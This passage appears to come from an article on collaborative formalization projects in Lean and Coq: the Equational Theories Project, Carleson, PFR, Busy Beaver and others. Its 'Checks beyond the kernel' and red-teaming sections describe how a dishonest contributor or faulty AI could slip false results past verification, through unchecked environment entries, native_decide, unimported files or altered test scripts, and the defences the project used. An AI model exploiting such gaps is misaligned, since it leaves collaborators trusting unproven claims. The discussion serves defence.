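Some participants had initially hoped that large language models would write many of the proofs, but the public models of the time contributed little. They helped to write code for the project's web tools and to complete lines of Lean. ChatGPT also suggested a set of rewriting rules for one law, E3523, which participants could verify and use to settle every implication from that law. On most of the difficult cases, though, Bolan and colleagues found that language models suggested nothing useful that people hadn't already thought of. Automated theorem provers, which involve no machine learning, contributed far more.

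Machine learning did better at guessing the answers. The participants trained a small neural network to read two laws, character by character, and predict whether the first implies the second. After training on 60% of the pairs, it correctly classified 99.7% of the pairs in a separate test set. Always answering "no" would have been correct about 63% of the time.

The network needed few training examples. It reached 99.3% accuracy after training on 1% of the pairs, and 92.2% after training on 0.1%. In a control experiment with random labels, its accuracy was 49.99%, as expected.

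It is less clear what the network had learned. It might have picked up patterns in the laws themselves or used transitivity to infer new answers from those it had seen. The small training sets suggest that transitivity isn't the whole explanation, but the participants had not run the experiment they proposed to distinguish these explanations. The answers are also very regular. A complete and correct table of them compresses to about 40 kilobytes, while the network takes up 700 kilobytes.

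A network with 99.7% accuracy would still get about 66,000 of 22 million answers wrong, with nothing to show which ones. Bolan and colleagues suggest using such a network to guide the provers, which would look first for a proof where it predicts "yes" and for a counterexample where it predicts "no".

### The distillation challenge

In March 2026 Tao and the mathematician Damek Davis launched a competition based on the results, hosted by the SAIR Foundation. In his announcement, *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, Tao asked how far people could condense the 22 million answers into a short, human-readable "cheat sheet".

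In the first stage, entrants wrote a cheat sheet of at most 10 kilobytes to help small, cheap language models answer the questions. According to daily.dev's summary of the announcement, the models scored about 50% without help, no better than chance, and the organizers planned to test the entries on 1,000 easy problems and 200 hard ones. *Birkhoff in 8.7 KB*, an account by the entrant debtirthasaha, describes a practice set of 1,000 problems split evenly between true and false implications, so always answering "no" would not have helped. Several cheat sheets enabled models to guess with reasonable accuracy.

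In the second stage, entrants submitted programs that had to work within fixed limits on computing resources and support every answer with a proof or counterexample in Lean. Kissas's entry, a Python program called Rózsa, tries quick methods first and then alternates between longer searches for proofs and for counterexamples. It solved 199 of the 200 problems in the main evaluation but finished sixth. In further tests, it proved many implications that depend on long chains of known results, but it had limited success when the only counterexamples were infinite.

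For each answer, the competition's software wrote the formal statement and Lean checked whether the submitted code proved it, so entrants couldn't gain credit by proving an easier statement.

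## The Equational Theories Project: how the work was organized

More than fifty people in different countries and time zones contributed to the project, and they generally knew each other much less well than co-authors usually do. Tao had no money to pay them or run the project. For the first two days he handed out the work in forum posts, as he had in the PFR project. This was becoming "extraordinarily time-consuming", Tao (2024) wrote in *Thoughts and impressions thread*, a forum discussion where participants recorded how the project was going. On the third day the organizers moved the tasks to GitHub, and over the next few weeks they automated most of the administration.

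### From a forum post to a merged proof

A participant who wanted to prove in Lean that one law doesn't imply another would usually begin on Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum. The project had its own channel there, with separate topics for particular implications, proof methods and design decisions. Others could point out a mistake in her idea or tell her that someone was already working on it. If the idea seemed sound, an organizer could open a task for it on GitHub.

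Tasks appeared on a public board, in a column headed "Unclaimed Outstanding Tasks". In *CONTRIBUTING.md*, Tao (2024) asked for comments on a draft guide for contributors, and Pietro Monticone, another organizer, later posted a fuller version. Under this guide, a participant claimed a task by commenting "claim" beneath it. If the task was free, a script assigned it to the participant and moved it to the next column. Each task had one holder at a time, and each person could hold only one task. Participants could give up a task by commenting "disclaim". They didn't have to rush, because nobody else could claim a task while they held it.

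She then wrote the proof in her own copy of the code and submitted a pull request. A comment with the pull request's number linked it to the task, but only if she had claimed the task. Scripts compiled the project with her proof and ran further checks. When she marked the pull request as ready, a maintainer read it and could approve it or ask for changes. Once a maintainer had merged it, the task moved to the "Completed" column and scripts added the result to the project's public tables.

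Tao had to follow the same procedure. On the eighth day he blocked direct changes to the main version of the code, including his own, and wrote that he would now presumably stop "regularly breaking the build".

People who didn't know Lean could add a written proof to the blueprint, as Petracci explains in *Collaboration and Innovation in the Equational Theories Project*. Participants could also enter a result in the code as a "conjecture", which here meant a result proved informally but not yet formalized. The project counted conjectures separately from finished results in its public totals. Matthew Bolan, later a co-author of the project's report, still knew no Lean two months after the launch. He had started posting because of a group theory problem that needed only pure mathematics.

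Small tasks with one owner didn't suit every contribution. Two days after the launch, Nicholas Carlini announced that he had generated 19,000 proofs with a program, and a little over an hour later he had 54,000. The organizers wanted groups to be able to submit such large batches without much coordination. Participants had to build tools to reduce the batches so that Lean could compile them in a reasonable time.

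Bolan and colleagues write that other large projects have since adopted the task system, including one to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Checks beyond the kernel

Compiling a Lean project leaves a few gaps that a dishonest contributor or a faulty AI system could exploit. Lean keeps a list, called the environment, of the definitions and theorems that later proofs may use. The kernel normally checks each item before Lean adds it to the list, but code can also add an item without this check. If someone added a false theorem this way, the kernel could accept later proofs that relied on it. The project therefore ran lean4checker, which uses the kernel to recheck the contents of the environment.

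Checking a proof again with the same kernel won't reveal a fault in that kernel. Such soundness bugs are rare, but the security site Openwall (2026) published a notice of one that let users prove a false statement in every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0. A separately written checker may not have the same fault. The project used lean4lean, a checker by the participant Mario Carneiro, and Bolan and colleagues believe that nobody had used it in this way before.

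The organizers also banned a tactic called native_decide. Lean can prove some statements by calculation, for example by testing every entry in a multiplication table. Normally the kernel does the calculation, which can be slow. With native_decide, Lean compiles the calculation into an ordinary program, runs it and accepts the answer. Users then have to trust the entire compiler. *Automated verification of native_decide* (GasStationManager, 2025) warns that people already know how to exploit the tactic to prove false statements.

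Proofs that use native_decide, and unfinished proofs that contain "sorry", depend on extra axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Rute (2025), in *Checks for correctness*, asked whether the project tested for such axioms. David Renshaw, who had worked on the project, replied that it automatically tested for them in every theorem tagged as one of its results.

### Finding an open question

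In the first days, participants worked from a hand-drawn diagram of the known implications. Within 48 hours, Tao thought it was reaching the limits of its usefulness, and volunteers began writing web tools to replace it.

A dashboard showed how many implications were proved, conjectured or unknown. A newcomer could choose a law in Equation Explorer to see which laws it implied, which laws implied it and which cases were open. Another tool, Graphiti, drew the laws as a diagram and could show any selected part of it. Zoltan Kocsis, who built three infinite magmas that together settled hundreds of open cases, doubted that he would have done so without Graphiti.

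Kocsis also wrote Finite Magma Explorer, which listed which of the 4,694 laws were satisfied by a multiplication table the user entered. If the table settled an open case, the program displayed a notice with instructions for submitting it. Users could therefore contribute without first learning which questions were open.

Scripts updated the data behind these tools after every change to the Lean code. But the project was still hard to follow. In late October Kevin Buzzard, who was watching from outside, asked which questions remained and complained that the forum was too active for a casual observer to tell. Tao replied with a summary that sorted the last 20 open implications into five groups. He also kept a daily log, which Petracci found especially useful for people who concentrated on their own task or didn't read the forum.

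### Faults that a proof check could not catch

In early October Tao suggested that participants look for ways "a glitchy AI" or a mischievous person could compromise the project. Shreyas Srinivas, a doctoral student in computer science and one of the maintainers, replied in *Authorship, Security, and Red Teaming* (2024) that a maintainer might merge a file that the project's main file didn't import. The scripts would never compile it, so the kernel would never check its proofs. Daniel Weber suggested a script to make sure that the project included every file, as Mathlib does. Srinivas also worried that someone might tamper with the test scripts. Some pull requests added more than 100,000 lines, and he could confirm only that the project included the code and that it compiled.

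Mistakes in definitions were a more ordinary danger. If someone had mistyped a law, others could have proved correct theorems about the wrong law. Tao was glad that the group had agreed on a numbering system early, because revising just eleven equations had already caused many typing errors.

Poorly organized code also passed the checks. The kernel accepted the project's own theory of free magmas, which duplicated material in Mathlib, because duplication doesn't make a proof incorrect. The organizers also put the whole initial list of laws into one file, which made some files too large. On the third day Vlad Tsyrklevich, who was new to Lean, reported that a file with just the definitions took a minute to load on his computer and was delaying his searches.

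Automated provers made the repository even larger. Srinivas put its peak size at 500,000 lines. Joe McCann, a software engineer, argued that the project should store the programs that generated proofs and rerun them when needed. Srinivas preferred to keep the proofs, because a program might not produce the same output a second time. Joachim Breitner, another maintainer, called it "a somewhat embarrassing omission" that the project had no tested package that others could use to repeat the searches. He conceded that preparing one might have been incompatible with the project's early speed, and that the omission mattered less once the proofs existed.

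Programs outside Lean also produced errors. In the first week of October, a reporting error briefly led participants to believe that they had proved or conjectured 99.958% of the answers, when the real figure was about 95%. The next month, Tsyrklevich found a bug in his calculations, which meant the table for finite magmas was less complete than people had thought.

In April 2025, Carneiro got an apparent contradiction from a script that explains why one law implies another. The script listed one theorem saying that law E374794 forces all elements to be equal, and another saying that the law does not. Both theorems were correct, but the first applied only to finite magmas. Tao (2025), in *Writing the paper*, suspected that the script had mixed up the finite and infinite cases.

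None of these errors put a false theorem into the Lean code, but they could mislead people about what the project had established. Participants had started but not finished a single Lean theorem covering the whole table, so that nobody would have to trust the programs that fill in most of the answers. Srinivas recalled that it used native_decide, the tactic the project had banned.

### The maintainers

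The project began with three maintainers and soon had four. They welcomed newcomers, opened tasks, reviewed all the code, developed the main definitions, repaired the scripts and helped people who were stuck on a proof. Bolan and colleagues compare the role to that of a principal investigator or senior postdoctoral researcher on a large experiment. A maintainer had to understand the mathematics, Lean and the software around it. For example, Srinivas was able to repair an early proof about the logic of equations because he had studied model theory.

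By the third day, Srinivas was reading enormous pull requests. After two and a half weeks, he concluded that maintenance was "a full time job" that left little time for mathematics. He thought the project could have reviewed the automated contributions better with more maintainers.

Bolan and colleagues regret not setting up a team of maintainers before the launch. They think having so few maintainers at first hindered proper review and led to design choices that were hard to undo, including the duplicated theory of free magmas. McCann was more forgiving. He thought nobody could sensibly build elaborate systems for an experiment that might not work, and that the next project could learn from this one.

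Tao, Carneiro and Srinivas disagreed about how much further a volunteer project could grow. In October 2024, Tao suggested that the Equational Theories Project was close to the maximum size and that anything larger would need paid maintainers. Carneiro replied that Mathlib was arguably larger and had run mostly on volunteer effort. He saw no obvious limit as long as the number of maintainers grew with the number of contributors. Tao then withdrew his claim that there was a hard upper bound. Srinivas objected that Mathlib had had years to turn contributors into maintainers, and that even its maintainers were struggling with a long review queue.

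Even on Carneiro's view, a larger project needs more human reviewers, because each pull request takes up some of a maintainer's time.

### Pace and credit

On the second day Srinivas complained that the format favoured "a certain competitive mindset geared for speed", because quick people finished most tasks before slower ones could start. Tao hoped harder tasks would suit people who worked more slowly. The claim system later protected anyone who had already taken a task, though people still had to be quick to claim the easy ones.

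Participants also had to decide who would be an author. Srinivas pointed out that an author traditionally takes responsibility for a whole paper, and that nobody could do this for the work of a hundred people. Tao at first favoured a collective name, as in the Polymath projects. Carneiro objected that the Polymath pseudonym had drawn attention to the projects' famous leaders. Tao added that many Polymath contributors, including himself, hadn't been able to count those papers in their universities' reviews. The group settled on an alphabetical list of real names and a separate document describing what each person did. The final report has 34 authors. Seven give no affiliation and two work for companies.

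### The organizers' explanation of the project's success

Bolan and colleagues list eight factors that seemed to help:

- The project had a clear end point and exact measures of progress. Participants could see how many implications were still unknown or waiting for a formal proof, and how much a small contribution reduced the number.
- The work was highly modular. People could apply one method to a few implications without understanding the rest of the project or asking for central approval.
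- Newcomers needed only a general familiarity with abstract algebra and no advanced knowledge of Lean. They could start formalizing proofs as soon as the code contained a few basic definitions.
- The questions ranged from easy to very hard, and partial progress was useful. A method that failed on one implication might work on a group of easier ones, which gave people a way to test it and left the project with more methods for the hardest cases.
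- Everyone used the same forum channel, repository, blueprint and formal language. Participants spent much of the early period agreeing on standards, including a contribution guide and a code of conduct.
- Custom visualization tools helped people choose problems and use each other's results before anyone had formalized them. For example, a participant could post a link to a finite counterexample and others could check it immediately.
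- Existing software, especially automated theorem provers, could handle many of the implications with little adaptation, although translating the output into Lean was sometimes difficult.
- The organizers were open to new methods. One later contributor introduced a useful theory that the first participants hadn't known about, and the group largely gave up on language models when other tools worked better.

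Comments from participants support parts of this list. Maxime Rinoldo, a software developer with no higher education in mathematics, found the project "surprisingly addictive" to watch and suspected this was because he could see measurable progress towards a definite goal. He made his own chart of the falling number of open questions.

The work became less modular as the questions got harder. By late November 2024 the participants had informal proofs for every remaining case, but about a dozen laws still had refutations that nobody had formalized. Tao observed that individuals were taking on whole implications instead of sharing out small lemmas. Carneiro worried that the people who had found the informal proofs would get bored and leave before anyone had written down all the details. It took almost five more months to finish the formal proofs.

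Using powerful software early may also have had a drawback. Bolan and colleagues suspect that automated provers settled some implications before anyone could look for a more interesting human proof. They developed a sophisticated theory of one law, E854, and later found finite counterexamples that made the theory unnecessary for the project. If they had found the counterexamples first, they wouldn't have developed the theory.

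### Limits of the project as evidence

The people who ran the project also wrote the account of why it succeeded. Tao drafted the list of lessons, called it "very much a tentative draft" and asked the other participants for corrections. Srinivas remarked during the project that they were collecting proofs but no performance metrics, so it is hard to say how much each factor mattered or how many hours of reviewing the kernel saved. Outsiders can at least read the public forum, which includes the abandoned ideas and the arguments about how to run the project.

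Tao also chose the problem to suit the method. Slides from a September 2025 talk by Bolan and colleagues list the features that, before choosing, he expected to help. He wanted a problem with many loosely connected parts, solutions that were easy to check, elementary mathematics, room for both human and computer methods, a measurable goal and an appealing way to display results. He also hoped that solving one part would help with others. Most of these features reappear in the list of success factors. Since the project had all of them, its success doesn't show which were necessary or how well the same organization would work on a problem that lacked them.

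Tao's fame probably drew people in, but it wasn't enough on its own. Carneiro joked that Tao was "good at making big splashes". Yet when Tao suggested the same problem on social media more than a year before the launch, some people found it interesting but nobody volunteered. By 2024 he had led the PFR project and could offer a repository, a forum and specific tasks. It would have been useful to compare the project with one that had the same tools but a less famous organizer.

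Many of the volunteers were highly skilled. When Srinivas and Carneiro debated whether the project could find enough good maintainers, Carneiro said that "it's not like we're aggregating the contributions of highschoolers here".

Nobody ran the project without Lean for comparison, but strangers could probably have handled most of the false implications without it. Small multiplication tables refute about 98% of them, and a short program can check a table no matter who submitted it. Lean was more useful for the long constructions of infinite magmas.

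Lorenzo Luccioli, who formalized the proof that E1516 does not imply E255 with Monticone and Petracci, found that one step required at least eight cases. The written proof discussed only one, and two of the others were problematic. Luccioli discovered the problems when the formalization was almost finished, and he thought a human reviewer could easily have missed the mistake.

Andrés Goens, another participant, asked whether Lean had caught the errors in this proof or had encouraged people to be less careful. Tao answered that in a project without Lean, he would like to believe someone would have found them while writing the paper. But he thought participants hadn't checked this proof carefully by hand because they knew it would eventually be formalized. The number of errors Lean caught is therefore a poor guide to how many would have survived without it.

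## Other collaborative formalizations compared

Six other projects differed from the Equational Theories Project in who planned the work and how outsiders could join. Five each set out to formalize an existing proof. The sixth, the Busy Beaver Challenge, took on an unsolved problem, and its participants had no shared proof assistant for most of its two years.

| Project and subject | Dates | People | Lines of code | Proof known at the start? | Who planned the work | How outsiders could join |
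|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flyspeck: packing equal spheres | 2003–2014 | 22 | About 500,000 | Yes, but referees never fully certified it | Thomas Hales | Through an international research collaboration |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment: a theorem of Clausen and Scholze | December 2020 – July 2022 | 18 | – | Yes, but Scholze was unsure of one part | Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, with Scholze's advice | Newcomers welcome |
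| PFR: sets with few distinct sums | From November 2023 | More than 20 | – | Yes, a recent one | Terence Tao | By claiming a listed task |
| Busy Beaver Challenge: how long small programs can run | March 2022 – July 2024 | About 50 | 37,827 | No | Nobody; participants chose their own tasks | Openly, even anonymously, in any programming language |
| Carleson: convergence of Fourier series | June 2024 – July 2025 | 28 | 35,600 | Yes, in a recent preprint | Mathematicians in Bonn | By claiming a listed task |
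| Buzzard's Fermat project | Grant by late 2023; continuing | – | – | Yes, since the 1990s | Kevin Buzzard | By claiming a listed task |

Dashes mark missing figures. The headcounts aren't strictly comparable, because some cover only authors and others include people who made small contributions.

### Flyspeck

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the usual pyramid of oranges. Their proof relied on long computer calculations. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that the proof did not appear in full until 2006, and that even then the referees had not completely certified it. Hales had announced Flyspeck, a project to formalize the result, in January 2003.

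Hales wrote a new version of the proof, published as a book, which the participants used as their blueprint instead of the original. To make a large collaboration possible, he kept the chapters as independent as he could and broke long proofs into short lemmas. He also reduced the number of major concepts, because each new one needs its own library of supporting facts. The participants kept revising the text as problems came up in the formalization.

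Even with this preparation, the group grew slowly. Gertrud Bauer, a doctoral student, and her supervisor, Tobias Nipkow, made the first contribution by verifying one of the computer programs in the proof. Flyspeck became a large international collaboration only after a conference in Hanoi in 2009. Work related to the project led directly to five doctoral theses. Hales estimates that the formal proof took about 20 work-years.

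The participants corrected hundreds of small errors. The most serious was in the original proof of a key estimate. They also found a bug in the program that listed possible counterexamples. The bug had not affected the 1998 result, but it caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two cases.

Nipkow's part was in the proof assistant Isabelle and the rest was in HOL Light, so neither kernel checked the entire proof. The team copied the Isabelle theorem into HOL Light word for word and used it there as an assumption. The two parts also defined a "planar" graph in very different ways, so someone had to prove a connection between the definitions before the parts could be combined. A proof assistant can make strangers' contributions compatible only if everyone uses the same system and definitions.

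### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020, Peter Scholze issued the challenge behind the Liquid Tensor Experiment because he wasn't sure his own proof was right. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) recounts that exactly half a year later, he announced that the participants had verified the entire part he was unsure about. Verifying the rest of the theorem took another 13 months.

Scholze advised the team throughout, and the community was happy to train newcomers, according to *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022). Few volunteers on other projects can consult the person who found the proof.

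Scholze benefited too. While looking for the proof, he could not keep all of its objects in his "RAM", as Commelin and Topaz quote him, and he thought readers would have the same trouble. He described Lean as an assistant for navigating the argument. This suggests that a formalization can help even the leading expert on a proof, as well as people who know little about it.

### The Carleson project

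A Fourier series rebuilds a repeating function by adding up waves of increasing frequency. In 1966 Lennart Carleson proved that, for a large class of functions, the sum converges to the original function at almost every point. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers formalized a recent, much more general theorem and then deduced a version of Carleson's result from it.

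In September 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) described the project on the social network Mathstodon as a massive group effort that had started "before the latest craze". People wrote all of its 35,600 lines except for some code from an AI agent called Aristotle, in one pull request submitted after the project was finished.

Planning began in autumn 2023. Mathematicians in Bonn and their collaborators had a careful 30-page proof, but it was written for specialists and left out many routine steps. After a very brief attempt to formalize it directly, the organizers decided they needed a more detailed plan. The mathematicians who had found the proof then wrote a blueprint with 179 lemmas, each intended to be understandable to someone outside the field from its statement, its proof and whatever these explicitly cited.

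Floris van Doorn, one of the organizers, wrote formal statements for most of the lemmas, so most volunteers only had to supply proofs. The project opened to the public in June 2024, before the blueprint was complete. Organizers posted tasks on Zulip, usually one lemma at a time, and recorded there whether each was available, claimed or completed.

The organizers also set two standards for code. About 9,600 lines contained general results intended for Mathlib, which the organizers tried to state as generally as possible. The other 26,000 lines were unlikely to be reused, so the organizers did not insist on Mathlib's style or polished proofs. Becker and colleagues write that this made the project accessible to more people.

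### When the plan is wrong

Formalizing the Carleson blueprint exposed small errors. The mathematicians had introduced most of them while filling in details that outsiders needed, so those errors were not in the original paper.

One error concerned regions called cubes. The blueprint treated a cube as the set of points inside it and assumed that this set determined the cube's size. But the theorem also applies to spaces with gaps, where this can fail. If a space has no points at distances between 1 and 100 from some centre, the balls of radius 2 and 50 around it contain the same points. Georges Gonthier, who had led the formalization of the Feit–Thompson theorem in group theory, noticed the problem. The team fixed it by storing the size as part of each cube.

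Volunteers could repair most mistakes themselves, for example by adding a missing assumption. Other repairs needed an analyst who understood the whole proof. In one lemma, the argument relied on two cubes overlapping, which the lemma's assumptions didn't guarantee. The repair required a larger constant and a new assumption about two balls. It worked because the proof used the lemma only once, in a place where the new assumption held.

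The blueprint gave explicit numbers for its constants, so a slightly larger constant in one lemma would have forced changes in every lemma that depended on it. The volunteers avoided this by writing each constant as a formula in the constants of earlier lemmas. When someone corrected a constant, Lean updated the ones that depended on it, and the team filled in the numbers at the end.

The group therefore still needed people who understood the whole proof, because when the kernel rejected a proof, someone had to decide whether the volunteers should look for another proof or change the statement.

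Language models may reduce the need for volunteers to write the proofs. A contributor to the Carleson project writes in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) that models could already formalize informal proofs by the time that project ended. *A blueprint for the formalization of norm-variation of multiple ergodic averages* (2026) describes a later project in analysis in which models generated almost all the code in a week, though the organizers formalized the main statements and definitions by hand.

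### PFR and its hand-kept task list

The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project was much quicker. Its theorem concerns a set A of equal-length strings of 0s and 1s, which are added position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0. If adding pairs of strings from A gives at most K times as many different sums as there are strings in A, then A fits inside shifted copies of a subgroup (a set closed under this addition) that is no larger than A. The number of copies needed is at most a constant times a fixed power of K. In the simplest case, A is itself a subgroup, so every sum lies in A, K is 1 and one copy is enough.

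Tao and his colleagues had only recently proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture when, on 13 November 2023, he asked for a channel on the Lean forum to formalize the proof. In the conversation, preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive, he warned that the channel "might start off rather low volume". Two weeks later, participants already expected to finish the formalization within another week or two.

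Tao kept the list of tasks by hand, which required no special software, but every claim to a task went through him. He could organize PFR this way because he could plan most of it alone. The proof was short and elementary, and he wrote a blueprint before most of the formalization began, borrowing heavily from the paper. Tao (2023) remarked during the project that maintaining the blueprint was as important as writing the Lean code. He thought a larger project would need a significant group of people to develop the plan while others wrote the code.

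After proving the main theorem, participants formalized several consequences and an argument by Jyun-Jie Liao that gives a smaller power of K. Reservoir's *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture* lists this second stage as completed. Participants then began to extend the theorem to other groups and to formalize a further improvement by Liao.

### Buzzard's Fermat project

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, and it relies on so much advanced number theory that nobody expected volunteers to formalize it in a few weeks. Kevin Buzzard's project to formalize the theorem has £1 million from the British research council EPSRC for five years.

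Even so, SPP 2026's *Formalizations in LEAN* was reporting by November 2023 that Buzzard's goal was only to reduce the theorem to major results from the 1980s. This would give volunteers a definite place to stop, but the formal proof would be incomplete because it would depend on results that nobody had yet formalized.

Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, lists two other promises he made to the funder. He is adding basic objects from modern number theory to Mathlib and writing an interactive document that will let people explore a modern version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was correct, so checking it was never the only purpose. When Anthropic announced in September 2026 that one of its models had formalized a complete older proof, he decided to continue the project.

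### The Busy Beaver Challenge

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It moves along an endless tape of cells, each of which holds a 0 or a 1, and it is always in one of a few states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table specifies what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. If the machine reaches a combination with no entry in the table, it halts.

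The fifth Busy Beaver number, BB(5), is the largest number of steps that a five-state Turing machine can take before halting when it starts on a tape of zeros. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this was the maximum required showing that every five-state machine still running after that many steps would run forever. No single algorithm can tell whether any given Turing machine will run forever, so nobody knew whether this could be settled for all five-state machines.

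There are 21¹⁰, or about 16.7 trillion, ways to fill in the table of a five-state Turing machine, but most don't need separate study. For example, if the first instruction is to write 0, move right and stay in the same state, the machine will move right forever, whatever the other nine entries are. This settles 21⁹ machines, nearly 800 billion, at once. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how filling in an instruction only when a machine needs it, and treating machines that differ only in the names of their states as the same, leaves 181,385,789 machines.

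Tristan Stérin launched a website for the problem in March 2022. Participants wrote programs called deciders, which take a machine and answer "halts", "doesn't halt" or "unknown". Blanchard, Deka and colleagues (2025), in *Turing machines deciders, part I*, describe several kinds:

- One decider records the machine's state, its position and everything on the tape after each step. If all of these are the same after step 40 and step 52, they will be the same again after step 64, and the machine will never halt.
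- Another looks for a pattern that repeats while moving along the tape.
- A third works backwards from the point where the machine would halt. If every possible history leads to a contradiction, the machine can't reach that point.

In the final proof, a decider for loops settled 175 million machines, about 97% of the total, with a limit of 130 steps. The deciders all failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these enters a loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps.

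Participants decided for themselves which machines to study. They shared more than 20 repositories of deciders, in languages from C++ to PHP. In *Coq proof of the 5th Busy Beaver value*, Stérin counts about 50 active contributors and describes the project as having no management. Most had no academic affiliation and had never met, and some remained anonymous. Seeing how many machines were left encouraged participants to continue, but many newcomers said the busy chat server was overwhelming.

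### How participants checked results before Coq

At first, the project had no clear rule for accepting a decider. Organizers tried holding a vote on each one, but this was tedious, and it wasn't clear what people were voting on.

The history of one decider, recorded in the forum thread bbchallenge's *[Decider] Backward reasoning*, shows how hard the checking was. Four participants found a bug in the first version, and the organizers withdrew its results. The repaired program settled 2,243,340 machines. Then someone found another bug, and the total fell to 2,035,610.

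Tony Guilfoyle, a newcomer to the project, tried to reproduce the result with his own program and got 2,035,598. He listed the 12 machines on which the programs disagreed. For each, he had found a starting tape from which the machine runs for 500 steps and then halts. This should have been impossible if the decider had correctly ruled out every route to halting. He asked whether he was "missing something obvious".

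He was right, and the decider was wrong. It saved each situation as text to avoid examining it twice. But the text didn't record where on the tape the saved section began, so two different situations could look identical and the program would skip one. The shortcut was also useless, because a correct backward search never reaches the same situation twice.

The organizers withdrew the results again on 2 October 2022. In bbchallenge's *[October 2nd 2022] Bug in backward reasoning, back to 3,574,222 machines* (2022), they said that the repaired decider would have to pass a new validation process. bbchallenge's *[Debate & Vote] Deciders' validation process* sets out the four conditions:

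1. The author publishes the decider and its results.
2. It settles at least 10% of the machines that remain.
3. Someone else reproduces it and gets matching results.
4. Someone writes a mathematical proof that the method is correct, and another person checks the proof.

The repaired program agreed with Guilfoyle's on all 2,035,598 machines, and the organizers accepted it. The bugs had led it to settle 207,742 machines without a valid reason. These machines did turn out to run forever, so its answers were correct, but nobody could have relied on them.

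The new process worked, but it took a lot of work because every decider needed a second programmer and every proof needed a second reader. Matching results also don't guarantee correctness, because two programmers can misunderstand a problem in the same way. And a proof that a method is correct doesn't show that the program follows the method.

The 10% rule kept this work manageable by excluding small contributions. Guilfoyle used about 12 hours of computing time to find 566 more machines that repeat a moving pattern, and another program could verify all of them in 0.4 seconds. The organizers didn't officially count them, because they were too small a share of the millions that remained.

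Guilfoyle suggested that deciders produce evidence with their answers. For a looping machine, the evidence could be two step numbers, and a short program could confirm that the machine was in the same situation at both. If people trusted this short program, he wrote, "we don't need to know anything at all about the Decider". A proof assistant's kernel works on the same principle. An organizer replied that deciders might eventually generate proofs for Coq or Lean to check, so that nobody would have to trust the deciders' code.

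### The Coq proof

Stérin had hoped for some formal proofs eventually and thought they might take five years, but participants began sooner on their own initiative. In 2022 Nathan Fenner verified some deciders in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The next year Maja Kądziołka started verifying others in Coq (now Rocq), and later provided proofs for 12 of the 13 exceptional machines, some of them jointly with Jason Yuen.

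In spring 2024 an anonymous participant, mxdys, released a Coq proof of the whole result. Other members had thought that verifying the complete list of machines inside a proof assistant would be too difficult and too slow. mxdys proved that the deciders were correct and that the list left out nothing that mattered, and ran both inside Coq. The first version took about 13 hours to check on an ordinary laptop. A Coq expert later helped reduce this to 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

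Including Kądziołka's proofs, the code runs to 37,827 lines, but the main statement and its definitions fit in a file of only 121. bbchallenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870* (2024) reports that independent experts confirmed that the statement meant what it should. They also looked for any sign that the proof exploited a bug in Coq, and none of this checking required knowing who mxdys was.

In an earlier attempt, Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, published a program in 2003 that he said settled every five-state machine except 43. It was about 6,000 lines of Pascal with no documentation, and others found it difficult to tell whether the results were valid. Later participants simplified and improved his main method and used it to settle more than 99.8% of the machines that don't simply loop.

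The Coq proof replaced both the website's database and the four-part validation process. Contributors no longer had to write a second version of each decider, and even a method that settled a handful of machines could be useful. Coq helped most with the claims that were hardest to test by running programs. These included the completeness of the list of 181 million machines and the proof for the machine Skelet #17, which had taken a separate paper to explain and almost 7,000 lines to formalize.

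The speed of the project's last stage wasn't due to Coq alone, because mxdys had two years of other people's work to build on and also invented new methods. In the earlier stage, strangers collaborated without a proof assistant. They wrote most of the important deciders and caught serious mistakes by rerunning each other's work. They could do this because anyone with a computer could test a claim about a particular machine, whereas the Carleson volunteers had no similar way to test a lemma in analysis.

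### Who can set the tasks

In the Carleson and PFR projects, volunteers chose from tasks that experts had prepared. Someone who understood the whole proof had to divide it into lemmas whose statements fit together. Nobody could claim tasks from a part of the blueprint until the experts had finished it. A volunteer could sometimes improve the plan, as Gonthier did, but he was exceptionally experienced.

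Participants in the Busy Beaver Challenge and the Equational Theories Project started with a list of questions, which served most of the purposes of a blueprint. They could try any method on any question, and a failed attempt didn't delay anyone else. Fenner and Guilfoyle could each pursue an idea without waiting for an organizer to turn it into a task.

A project that follows an expert's plan can still be large. Becker and colleagues report that PNT+, which is formalizing several versions of a known theorem about how common prime numbers are, had 75 contributors by September 2026. That is more than twice the number of authors on the Equational Theories Project's report, though the two figures count people differently. Experts can keep many volunteers busy with enough well-prepared lemmas, but the volunteers lack the freedom to go in a direction the experts didn't foresee.

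Projects that work through long lists of questions have their own weakness, because the easy questions go first and the hard ones are left. Of about 50 active contributors to the Busy Beaver Challenge, 19 did work that became part of the Coq proof, and individuals spent months on the last machines. If even one machine had remained undecided, BB(5) would still be unknown. Participants have since reduced the number of undecided six-state machines from about 33 billion to 1,214. One of these, called Antihydra, halts only if a certain sequence of numbers, starting from 8, ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. This question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously difficult problem about repeated arithmetic. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6).

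## Who contributes and who reviews: records from shared Lean repositories

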